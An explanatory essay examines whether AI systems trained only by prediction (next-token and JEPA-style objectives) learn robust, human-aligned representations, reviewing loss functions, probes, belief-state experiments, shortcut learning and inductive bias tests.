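# Whether learning by prediction alone gives AI systems robust and aligned representations

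## Learning by prediction, and what robust and aligned mean

Self-supervised learning trains an AI system on raw data, such as text, images, sound or video, without labels from people. In its most common form, the system learns by prediction. A training program hides part of each input, the model guesses the hidden part from the rest, and the program compares the guess with the truth and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next guess in a similar case is closer. Large language models begin this way, by predicting the next word of human-written text. Video models learn in much the same way. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video without labels.

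Much of the method's appeal is that labels cost money and raw recordings are nearly free. Developers can also reuse the trained model for other work. Assran and colleagues, for example, built a robot controller on top of theirs with less than 62 hours of robot video. Such reuse depends on the model having learned the right things from its data, but nobody directly chooses what it learns. Räsänen (2026) points out in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* that what such a model learns to represent depends on the data, the learning procedure, the design of the network and even its starting values.

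Suppose a short film shows a ball rolling across a lawn from left to right and disappearing behind a box, while leaves flicker in the wind in the background. A training program shows a model the first half of the film and scores its prediction of the second. To predict well, the model has to keep track of the ball's speed and direction while the ball is hidden. The leaves' rough colour and place are easy to predict, but the exact position of each leaf two seconds later depends on gusts that the first half does not reveal. Nobody labels the ball as more important than the leaves, so if the model comes to treat them differently, the difference has to come from the data, the network and the way the program scores predictions.

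### Three ways to score a guess

The scoring rule, or objective, is a formula that turns each guess into a number, the loss, which training then makes as small as it can. For text the usual rule is cross-entropy:

L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the words so far, xₜ₊₁ is the word that came next, and p is the probability the model gave that word. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the text is "the ball rolled behind the" and the next word is "box". A model that gave "box" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models compute p. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, compares that list with a stored list for each word in the vocabulary, and gives higher probabilities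 to the words whose lists match better.

Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. The model can therefore handle text that could continue in more than one way. If "box" follows half the time and "tree" the other half, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half. This works because a vocabulary is finite. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist behind the third objective below, says in an interview (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*) that the same approach fails for video because nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible frames.

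An older rule for video has the model output a single prediction and measures its distance from the truth. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, used this form:

L = ‖G(X) − Y‖²

X stands for the frames the model receives, G(X) for the frames it predicts, and Y for the frames that followed. The double bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences between G(X) and Y at every pixel.

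Now suppose that the box hides a bump, so that half the time the ball comes out on the right and half the time it rolls back out on the left. Consider one pixel to the right of the box, which will be white (1) if the ball is there and black (0) if it is not. If a model always predicts white, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it predicts grey (0.5), its squared error is 0.25 every time. The film with the lowest average error therefore shows two half-transparent balls, one on each side of the box, which never happens in reality.

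The reason is general. Write μ for the average of all the futures that could follow what the model has seen, and ŷ for the model's prediction. Then

average of ‖Y − ŷ‖² = average of ‖Y − μ‖² + ‖μ − ŷ‖²

*FutureWorld* (2026), a paper on video generation, interprets the first term on the right as the uncertainty that remains in the given context, and the second as the prediction's distance from the average future. The first term does not contain ŷ, so a better prediction cannot shrink it. Training can only bring ŷ closer to μ, the average future, which is blurry.

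The blur comes from asking for one guess and scoring it by squared error, and that cause matters more to the model's representation than the blurry look does. The best guess depends only on the average future, so representing the two possible futures separately doesn't improve the score. Every pixel also counts equally, so a tree that fills half the frame affects the score more than a small ball does. Predicting pixels doesn't have to produce blur. Mathieu and colleagues got sharper frames by adding a second network that learned to tell generated frames from real ones. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture step by step, can produce one definite future at a time.

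LeCun's alternative leaves pixels out of the score altogether. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a representation of the hidden part of the input. It has an encoder, f, which turns frames into lists of numbers, and a predictor, g, which takes the encoder's output for the visible part and guesses the output for the hidden part. In V-JEPA 2, the video model of Assran and colleagues, the loss is

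L = ‖g(f(x), m) − sg(f′(y))‖₁

where x is the film with patches removed, y is the complete film, and m marks where the missing patches were. The small 1 means that the program adds up absolute differences instead of squares, and it does so only for the missing patches. The target comes from f′, a copy of the encoder that follows the original slowly, as a moving average of its past settings. The letters sg, for "stop-gradient", mean that training treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the guess.

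This rule allows an encoder to leave out whatever is unpredictable. Assran and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for result with nearly the same scene, in which the representation keeps the path of a moving object and drops the precise location of each leaf on a tree. The formula permits this outcome but does not guarantee it, since it contains no terms for objects or leaves. It also does not distinguish unpredictable details from unimportant ones. If the ball could come out on either side of the box, a predictor that gives a single answer cannot match both representations, and the loss would be lower if the encoder left out which side the ball came out on. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) replaces the single-answer predictor with a probabilistic one.

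An encoder that is free to leave things out could leave out everything. Suppose it outputs the same list of numbers, c, for every film. The target is then always c, so a predictor that always outputs c has a loss of zero, but, as *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out, the model has learned nothing useful about the world. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the encoder's outputs vary, but only along a few of the available directions. Pixel prediction is much less prone to collapse, because no decoder can recover many different films from the same list.

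Something therefore has to stop the encoder from discarding information about the input. V-JEPA 2 relies on the stop-gradient and the slow copy. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, class such devices as implicit because no term in the loss measures whether the representation still holds that information. Other designs add an explicit term, such as one that forces the encoder's outputs to vary independently of one another across inputs. Balestriero and LeCun compare the usual mix of safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and propose replacing it with a single term that pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution.

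Masked prediction applies these scores to a missing piece anywhere in the input, whether past, present or future. Masked autoencoders predict the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts their representations. *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) discusses contrastive learning alongside the other methods. Contrastive learning also works on representations, but it trains the model to pick out, from many candidates, the one that comes from the same original as a given input. A model that gives every input the same representation therefore fails the task.

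### Reading a representation

A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from an input. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of line drawings of cylinders, which an encoder could reduce to a few numbers for each cylinder's height, width, orientation and location. Quantities like these, which generate the picture but are not explicit in it, are called latent variables. For the film, they would include the ball's position and velocity. While the ball is behind the box, no frame shows its position, so the model has to carry that information forward from earlier frames. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that many world models, which are systems that simulate how an environment changes, keep a running state for this purpose.

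Real representations do not have a separate number for each latent variable, and *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows why latent prediction gives no reason to expect one. If an encoder and predictor have zero loss, the loss stays at zero when the encoder's outputs are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the predictor is changed to match. The objective therefore does not determine the coordinates. One training run may spread the ball's position over a hundred numbers, and another over a different hundred.

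A linear probe gets round this. A researcher freezes the model, runs it on films for which the true position of the ball is on record, and looks for a weighted sum of the representation's numbers that gives the position:

position ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

The z's are the numbers in the representation. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b by least squares, then checks the result on films not used in the fit. To predict categories, such as "ball" or "no ball", Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used softmax(Wh + b), which turns several weighted sums of the representation h into probabilities. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the model without affecting it.

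A linear probe is limited to a weighted sum because it is meant to measure how much of the interpretation the encoder has already done. The raw pixels already contain all the information the film has about the ball, and no encoder can add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a page of computer code, which contains all the information in the photograph but would not help anyone see the danger and run away.

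The choice of which patches to score during training affects a good deal of what can be read from a model's representations, as Mur-Labadia and colleagues found with V-JEPA 2. The model recognises actions well, but a linear probe for the distance of objects from the camera had an error of 0.682 on a standard set of indoor scenes. When the researchers extended the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones, the error fell to 0.474. Accuracy on an action-recognition test also fell, from 72.8 to 62.5 per cent, and they had to change the training again to recover most of the lost accuracy.

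A poor probe score may mean that the researcher tested for the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from a player's standpoint, were 99 per cent accurate.

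A good probe score can also mislead. In a test on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent, so a score means little without a baseline. More elaborate probes can learn the task themselves, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) warns, and the headline action-recognition scores for V-JEPA 2 come from a probe with four layers. Most importantly, a probe may read a quantity from a representation even when that quantity has no effect on the model's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger test, in which researchers shift the representation along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the direction matters, but the test doesn't show how the model uses it.

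### What counts as robust, and the two questions in "aligned"

A representation is robust if it still supports correct readouts when conditions differ from those of training. To test this, a researcher fits a probe under the original conditions and applies it, without refitting, under new ones. Conditions can change in three quite different ways.

- **Changed conditions.** Film the lawn at dusk, in winter or with a cheaper camera. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, describes the medical counterpart, in which equipment and patient populations differ from one hospital to the next. His ideal is a representation that is statistically independent of such nuisances.
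- **Misleading cues.** Suppose that in every training film the leaves happened to lean left whenever the ball was about to roll back. The leaves would then predict the ball. The test breaks this link and checks whether the readout follows the ball or the leaves. A cue of this kind, which works in the training data and fails elsewhere, is a shortcut.
- **Deliberately altered inputs.** Someone who wants the system to fail changes the pixels, perhaps by too little for a viewer to notice, and picks the change that throws the readout off the most.

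A model may cope with winter conditions and still be fooled by an attacker, so anyone who claims that a model is robust should name the test used. The claim should also be based on correct answers, not just stable ones. Dutta and colleagues measured how well image models withstand occlusion, and scored I-JEPA, the image version of latent prediction, at 0.79 and a masked autoencoder at 0.55. If such scores record only how little a representation changes, they should be reported with a check on what the representation contains, because a collapsed encoder gives every input the same representation.

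The meaning of "aligned" varies more. Dutta and colleagues call a training method alignment-based when it matches the representations of two versions of one image. Assran and colleagues use "aligning" to mean connecting their video encoder to a language model so that the combined system can answer questions about videos. Neither use concerns human concepts or human aims, though two other uses of the word do.

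A human-aligned representation treats as similar the things that people treat as similar. Given a film of the ball vanishing behind the box in summer, a film of the same event in winter, and a film of the empty lawn in summer, most people would probably group the two ball films together. An encoder that groups the two summer films because their foliage looks alike is not aligned in this sense, even if a probe can read the ball's position from it perfectly. Speech researchers already run similar tests, and Räsänen mentions one that compares models' similarity judgments about pairs of words with those of people.

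A system has goal alignment if its behaviour serves what its developers intend. An encoder by itself only outputs numbers, so goal alignment becomes relevant once another part of the system turns predictions into actions or answers. In the robot version of V-JEPA 2, people supply a picture of the desired result, and a planner looks for movements whose predicted outcome is close to it. Whether the robot does what its developers intend depends on the picture, the planner and the predictor.

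Either kind of alignment can occur without the other. A burglar divides a house into doors, locks and valuables much as its owner does, but his aims conflict with the owner's. A machine that sorts parcels by features no person would think of may still do its job very well for the post office.

Researchers hold four main positions on what learning by prediction alone can achieve. The most hopeful, which LeCun has pursued for years, is that a system that learns to predict well enough comes to understand the structure behind its data, for instance that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Sceptics hold that a model can predict well from shortcuts and never learn the laws that produced the data. Others draw on predictive processing, the theory that brains perceive and learn by predicting sensory input and correcting the errors, and argue that watching is not enough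 and a learner must also act. The fourth position is that a system trained purely to predict has no goals of its own.

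## The case that prediction uncovers the world's hidden structure

The best-known version of this argument is about text. In a March 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model trained to predict human writing could at most match people. Sutskever answered that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that people's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model can fully account for the statistics of that writing only by working out those thoughts, feelings and ideas. He added that a model this good could also guess how a person with more insight than anyone alive would behave, and so surpass the people it learned from.

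Shop receipts illustrate the reasoning. A model trained on them can learn from repetition that the word "total" comes near the bottom, but to predict the total on a receipt it has never seen, it has to add up the prices. The argument depends on the model predicting well, though. Totals are a tiny part of the text, so a model that gets everything else right already has a low average loss, and Sutskever's reasoning doesn't show that further training will teach it to add up the prices.

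### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun agrees that a system can learn about the world by predicting it, though not by predicting every pixel. The position paper in which LeCun (2022) set out the JEPA design also offers a way to handle the ball that may come out on either side of the box. The predictor gets an extra input, z, which stands for whatever the visible part of the film does not reveal. The error is then

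E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where s_x and s_y are the representations of the visible and hidden parts, Pred is the predictor, and D is the distance between its guess and the truth. LeCun's example is a film of a car approaching a fork in the road. The representations hold the car's position, direction and speed, and leave out the trees and the texture of the pavement. The extra input is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. The program uses whichever value gives the smaller error, so the encoder pays no penalty for recording which way the car went.

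The extra input z can also carry too much information. If z held as much as s_y, the predictor could ignore the film and copy z with zero error. LeCun therefore wants z to hold as little information as possible, while s_x and s_y hold as much as possible about their inputs and s_y stays easy to predict from s_x. He hopes these competing demands will uncover structure. An encoder that keeps as much predictable information as it can should keep the car and drop the trees.

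LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs on this argument. The company accepts that predicting raw data has worked astonishingly well for language, but rejects the method for data from cameras and other sensors. In a September 2026 keynote, available in Chinese as Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun argued that babies can learn a good deal by watching, because they can hardly affect the world before the age of three months.

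Some optimists disagree with LeCun about predicting pixels. Leiphone reports that the developers of video generators such as Sora and Genie are betting that physical laws will emerge by themselves once the frames are realistic enough. LeCun also expects little from text. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. In October 2026, he classed next-word prediction as an inefficient kind of JEPA in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026).

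How much a model gains by not reconstructing pixels depends on the noise in the data. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) derived this exactly for linear models, on data made of a few important components plus irrelevant noise. Both methods start from distorted copies of an input. Reconstruction trains a model to rebuild the original, while joint embedding trains it to give the copies matching representations. Reconstruction makes a model focus on whatever varies most, so joint embedding is safer when the noise is strong, as when leaves fill most of the frame. When the noise is weak, reconstruction is preferable because it depends less on well-chosen distortions.

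In both cases, however, the model recovers the important components only if the distortions resemble the noise closely enough. More data does not make up for a poor match, though it does when the model is trained with labels. This weakens the idea that structure comes out of latent prediction alone, because choosing the distortions already gives the model some information about which details don't matter.

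### What a good predictor has to keep track of

Neither Sutskever nor LeCun specifies exactly what a good predictor has to represent. Computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction, does so for data that come from a hidden process, as a small example can show.

Suppose a hidden switch is in one of two states, A or B. At each step it emits a 1 or a 0. The chance of a 1 is 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. The switch then keeps its state with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the symbols and begins with even odds. If the first symbol is a 1, Bayes' rule gives

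P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The switch may have flipped since, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance of another 1 is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states, here 0.74 and 0.26, are called a belief state. Repeating the calculation for longer histories gives these values:

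| Symbols so far | Probability of A at the next step | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two histories contain the same symbols, but the more recent symbol matters more because the switch may have flipped in between. A model that only counted 1s would make the same prediction for both histories and so predict less well.

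Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the general rule as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the new symbol. Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting from one given state, emits x and moves to another given state. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new entries, and dividing by it makes them sum to one. For the switch and the symbol 1, the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). A belief of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

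With only two states, the belief contains no information beyond the forecast for the next symbol, because each number can be calculated from the other. With three states, the belief can contain more, as in Shai and colleagues' example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts watching this process at an unknown point.

- **After 0, 1**, the random bit must come next. The 0 cannot have been the random bit, because a fixed 0 would have followed it.
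- **After 1, 0**, either symbol may have been the random bit. If it was the 0, a fixed 0 comes next, and if it was the 1, a fixed 1 comes next. The two cases are equally likely.

After either history, the next symbol is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 in the second. If the next symbol turns out to be 0, an observer who kept the histories apart knows that the symbol after 0, 1, 0 is 0 and the symbol after 1, 0, 0 is 1. An observer who merged them because they gave the same odds for the next symbol has to guess. To predict every next symbol as well as possible, a model has to keep apart any two histories that give different odds for any part of the future.

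The theory supports a version of Sutskever's claim, with a limit he did not mention. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, and prediction cannot tell them apart. Shai and colleagues expect a model to settle on the beliefs that belong to a minimal process of this kind. If some part of the real process never affects what an observer sees, representing it would not help a model predict.

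### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network represents the beliefs an ideal observer would hold. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the hidden state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the beliefs that follow from all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded 64 numbers from the transformer's final layer for each history. When they fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs, the fractal appeared in the map's output.

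A flexible enough fit can find patterns that are not there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the histories and applied it to the rest. It emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (a value of 1 would be a perfect fit). For distances between next-symbol odds, the R² was only 0.31. The transformer therefore distinguished histories even when the difference did not yet affect the odds for the next symbol. The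 whole pattern appeared only when all the layers were taken together.

Theory alone did not guarantee that a transformer would represent beliefs linearly. A recurrent network carries only a running state from one step to the next, so that state must contain the belief if the network is to predict perfectly. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer, which can look back at all the earlier symbols at each step. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Later work has explained some of the mechanism. *Constrained belief updates* describes how attention, which lets a transformer look back, moves information around until the belief pattern is complete. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the three-state experiment to a range of model sizes.

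Real scenes are far more complex than a process with three to five hidden states. They have many parts, and each part multiplies the number of combined states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on symbols that each combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, giving 432 possible symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's representation. Larger transformers with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the full 242, gave similar results. The training data didn't mark the symbols as composites, so the transformer had to learn the parts from the statistics.

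The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which symbols are fake can no longer treat the five processes separately without losing accuracy. The transformers still began with about ten dimensions. They used more only later, and only when the noise was heavy enough to make the extra dimensions worthwhile. Shai and colleagues see this as a reason for "representational optimism", and it is one if the world is made of nearly independent objects. But it also shows that the network's own bias, rather than the structure of the world, can lead it to a simpler description over a more accurate one, at least for a while.

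*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to real language. One language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its internal numbers, at every token, in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. A smaller model then learned to predict about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear probe on the smaller model identified the active direction correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer that knew the ring and had full access to the first model. The smaller model's representations of the eight directions also partly formed a ring, and the true order fitted them best of the 2,520 possible orders.

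### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Before the work on belief states, much of the evidence came from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and found that probes could recover which pieces stood where. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found the simpler "mine" and "yours" code. Shai and colleagues regard the board as another belief state, because the position determines which moves can follow.

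All of these results face the usual objection to probes, that the model may not use the information they read. One of Jerpelea's controls shows that a probe can score well even on a model that never learned the structure in question. Jerpelea trained another copy on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, so it had no ring to learn. On the original text, a probe for the ideal beliefs still reached an R² of 0.41 on this copy, against 0.49 on the model trained with the ring. Most of the score evidently came from recognising the current direction in the recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring, citing as support that the two models tie before the first change of direction, when such knowledge cannot help.

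Shai and colleagues admit that they showed only that the beliefs are present, and did not test whether the transformer computes its predictions by updating them. They can reply that the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, because theory predicted its intricate shape in advance and the shape became more accurate as the transformer's predictions improved. The beliefs therefore probably have something to do with prediction, but the evidence for this is only a correlation.

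Interventions are better evidence, and the Othello work is still among the clearest examples. Li and colleagues altered the transformer's internal activations so that a probe read a different piece on one square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. For ordinary language models, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how estimates of numerical quantities lie along curved surfaces in the representation. It concluded that interventions must follow these curves to effectively control the estimates and the behaviour that depends on them. The results so far cover only numbers, because the corresponding quantities in everyday prose are much harder to specify.

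Even a belief state that drives a model's predictions may be useful only for the task the model was trained on. Sceptics therefore prefer the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a model uses the same structure when it learns something new.

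## The case that prediction learns shortcuts instead of laws

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses Ptolemy's astronomy to show that accurate predictions can come from a poor model of the world. Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre of the universe and still predicted well where the Moon would appear in the sky. It also implied, falsely, that the Moon came twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. Checking only the Moon's direction would not have revealed this error.

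Sceptics apply the same reasoning to neural networks. A prediction loss depends only on a model's outputs, and only on its outputs for the training data. Write θ and θ′ for the internal numbers of two models, and f for the function that each computes. Then

if f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every training input x, then L(θ) = L(θ′)

The two models may work quite differently inside, and they may disagree on every input missing from the training data. One might contain a law of motion and the other a long list of special cases. If training arrives at the law, the reason must be the learner's inductive bias, not the loss. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects this with the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, no learning method extrapolates better than any other, so a method that works well must have an inductive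 bias that suits the world it is used in.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it solved at least 99 per cent of the training problems, but for tens of thousands of steps it solved almost none of the problems outside the training set. It passed 99 per cent on those only after about 79,000 steps. Near-perfect training accuracy was therefore compatible with both memorised answers and a general method.

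Latent prediction has the same problem. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) describes the latent prediction objective as underdetermined on its own, which is why designers add loss terms, build structure into the network or use a pretrained encoder.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ internally, as a comparison of two drawings shows. Large and varied data may make it hard for a network to rely on special cases, and that may be enough to get the outputs right, but correct outputs don't determine how the network represents things internally.

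### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the hope that good representations develop by themselves as data and computing power grow. The paper compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

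One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The site set no target. The other network had the same arrangement of neurons but started from random weights, and the researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make it reproduce the skull.

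The two networks' pictures look identical, but when the researchers drew each neuron's activity as a picture, those drawings differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the last layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, this opened the mouth or closed an eye and left the rest a recognisable skull, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

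Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, here one for each side of the face, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models.

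GPT-3's mistakes in addition suggest what learning a shortcut could look like. It added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both versions right. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have acquired one general procedure for adding, or may just have seen enough examples to cover more cases.

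The skull is weak evidence about large models. Representing symmetry only once has no benefit for a network trained on a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two halves. The training was also supervised, with the right colour given for every pixel. It is also unclear whether gradient descent is the cause, because an earlier experiment that used evolution to reproduce Picbreeder images also produced bloated networks. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

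Sheppard and colleagues have since shown that gradient descent can find more regular representations if the loss rewards them. They added a second network that tries to compress the first one's activations, and trained the first on

L = L_task + λL_aux

where L_aux is the compression error and λ sets its weight. Networks trained in this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular neurons and produced nearly the same picture. On the division problems, the transformer generalised in about 12 times fewer steps than one trained only with the usual penalty on large weights. The added term thus improved learning as well as the look of the neurons, though so far only on small problems.

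### From orbits to a law of gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Newton later explained these orbits by a force, and could then solve problems that Kepler's ellipses did not cover. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeated the last position.

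The training data contained no forces, but Newton's law gives them from the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer, which means that they continued its training on a small new dataset. The new task was to output the force vector on each planet of our own solar system, and they supplied the right answer at 1 per cent of the points. Its answers at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 two-body systems, and ran a symbolic regression on its answers. This is a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of the answers it returned five different formulas, among them

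F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. As a control, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples.

The five formulas are weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer applies different laws to different slices of the data. Each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, so nothing about the samples would lead the transformer to apply a different law to each. More likely, its answers follow no short formula, and the program found a different bad fit each time. The control does show that the task was feasible and that the program could find the right law from good answers.

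A smaller test used three language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training data presumably described Newton's law many times. The researchers gave them a planet's track with 10 of its 450 force values and asked for the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so a failure to predict it might be a special case. The inductive bias probe is a more general test of what a model assumes when it has only a few examples of something new. Researchers first choose a set of states that the model might have learned, such as the positions on a game board. They invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare the copies' answers. The two scores are

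R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model respects state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes states. The probabilities are averages over many tasks and pairs of inputs.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. That makes four inputs and two states. Each task gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, so there are four equally likely tasks. In every task, the learner sees the labels for R and RRRL and has to answer for all four sequences. Three possible learners would score as follows:

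| What the learner goes by | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which moves are legal | 1 | 0 |

The learner that relies on position always gives matching answers to sequences that end at the same position. Its answers for different positions match only in the two tasks where both positions have the same label, so its D-IB is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the best a correct learner can do here.

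The learner that groups sequences by their last move puts R with RR, and RRL with RRRL. Sequences that end in the same place then get matching answers only half the time. Of the four pairs that end in different places, two always match and two match half the time. The average match rate for these pairs is 0.75, so the D-IB is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

Every move is legal at positions 2 and 3, so the third learner cannot distinguish them. It gives the same answer for all four sequences, so its R-IB is perfect and its D-IB is zero.

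Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a perfect learner gets 1 on both. They trained several kinds of network to predict moves on such a line (the lattice problem) and in Othello, then fine-tuned each on 100 small tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks that started from random weights. The table gives results for the transformer and the LSTM, an older, recurrent design.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
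|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

After training on moves, both networks' top predictions were always legal on the lattice and were legal more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. But learning Othello moves did not bring the transformer's extrapolations any closer to the state of the board, partly because it behaved somewhat like the third learner above. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves.

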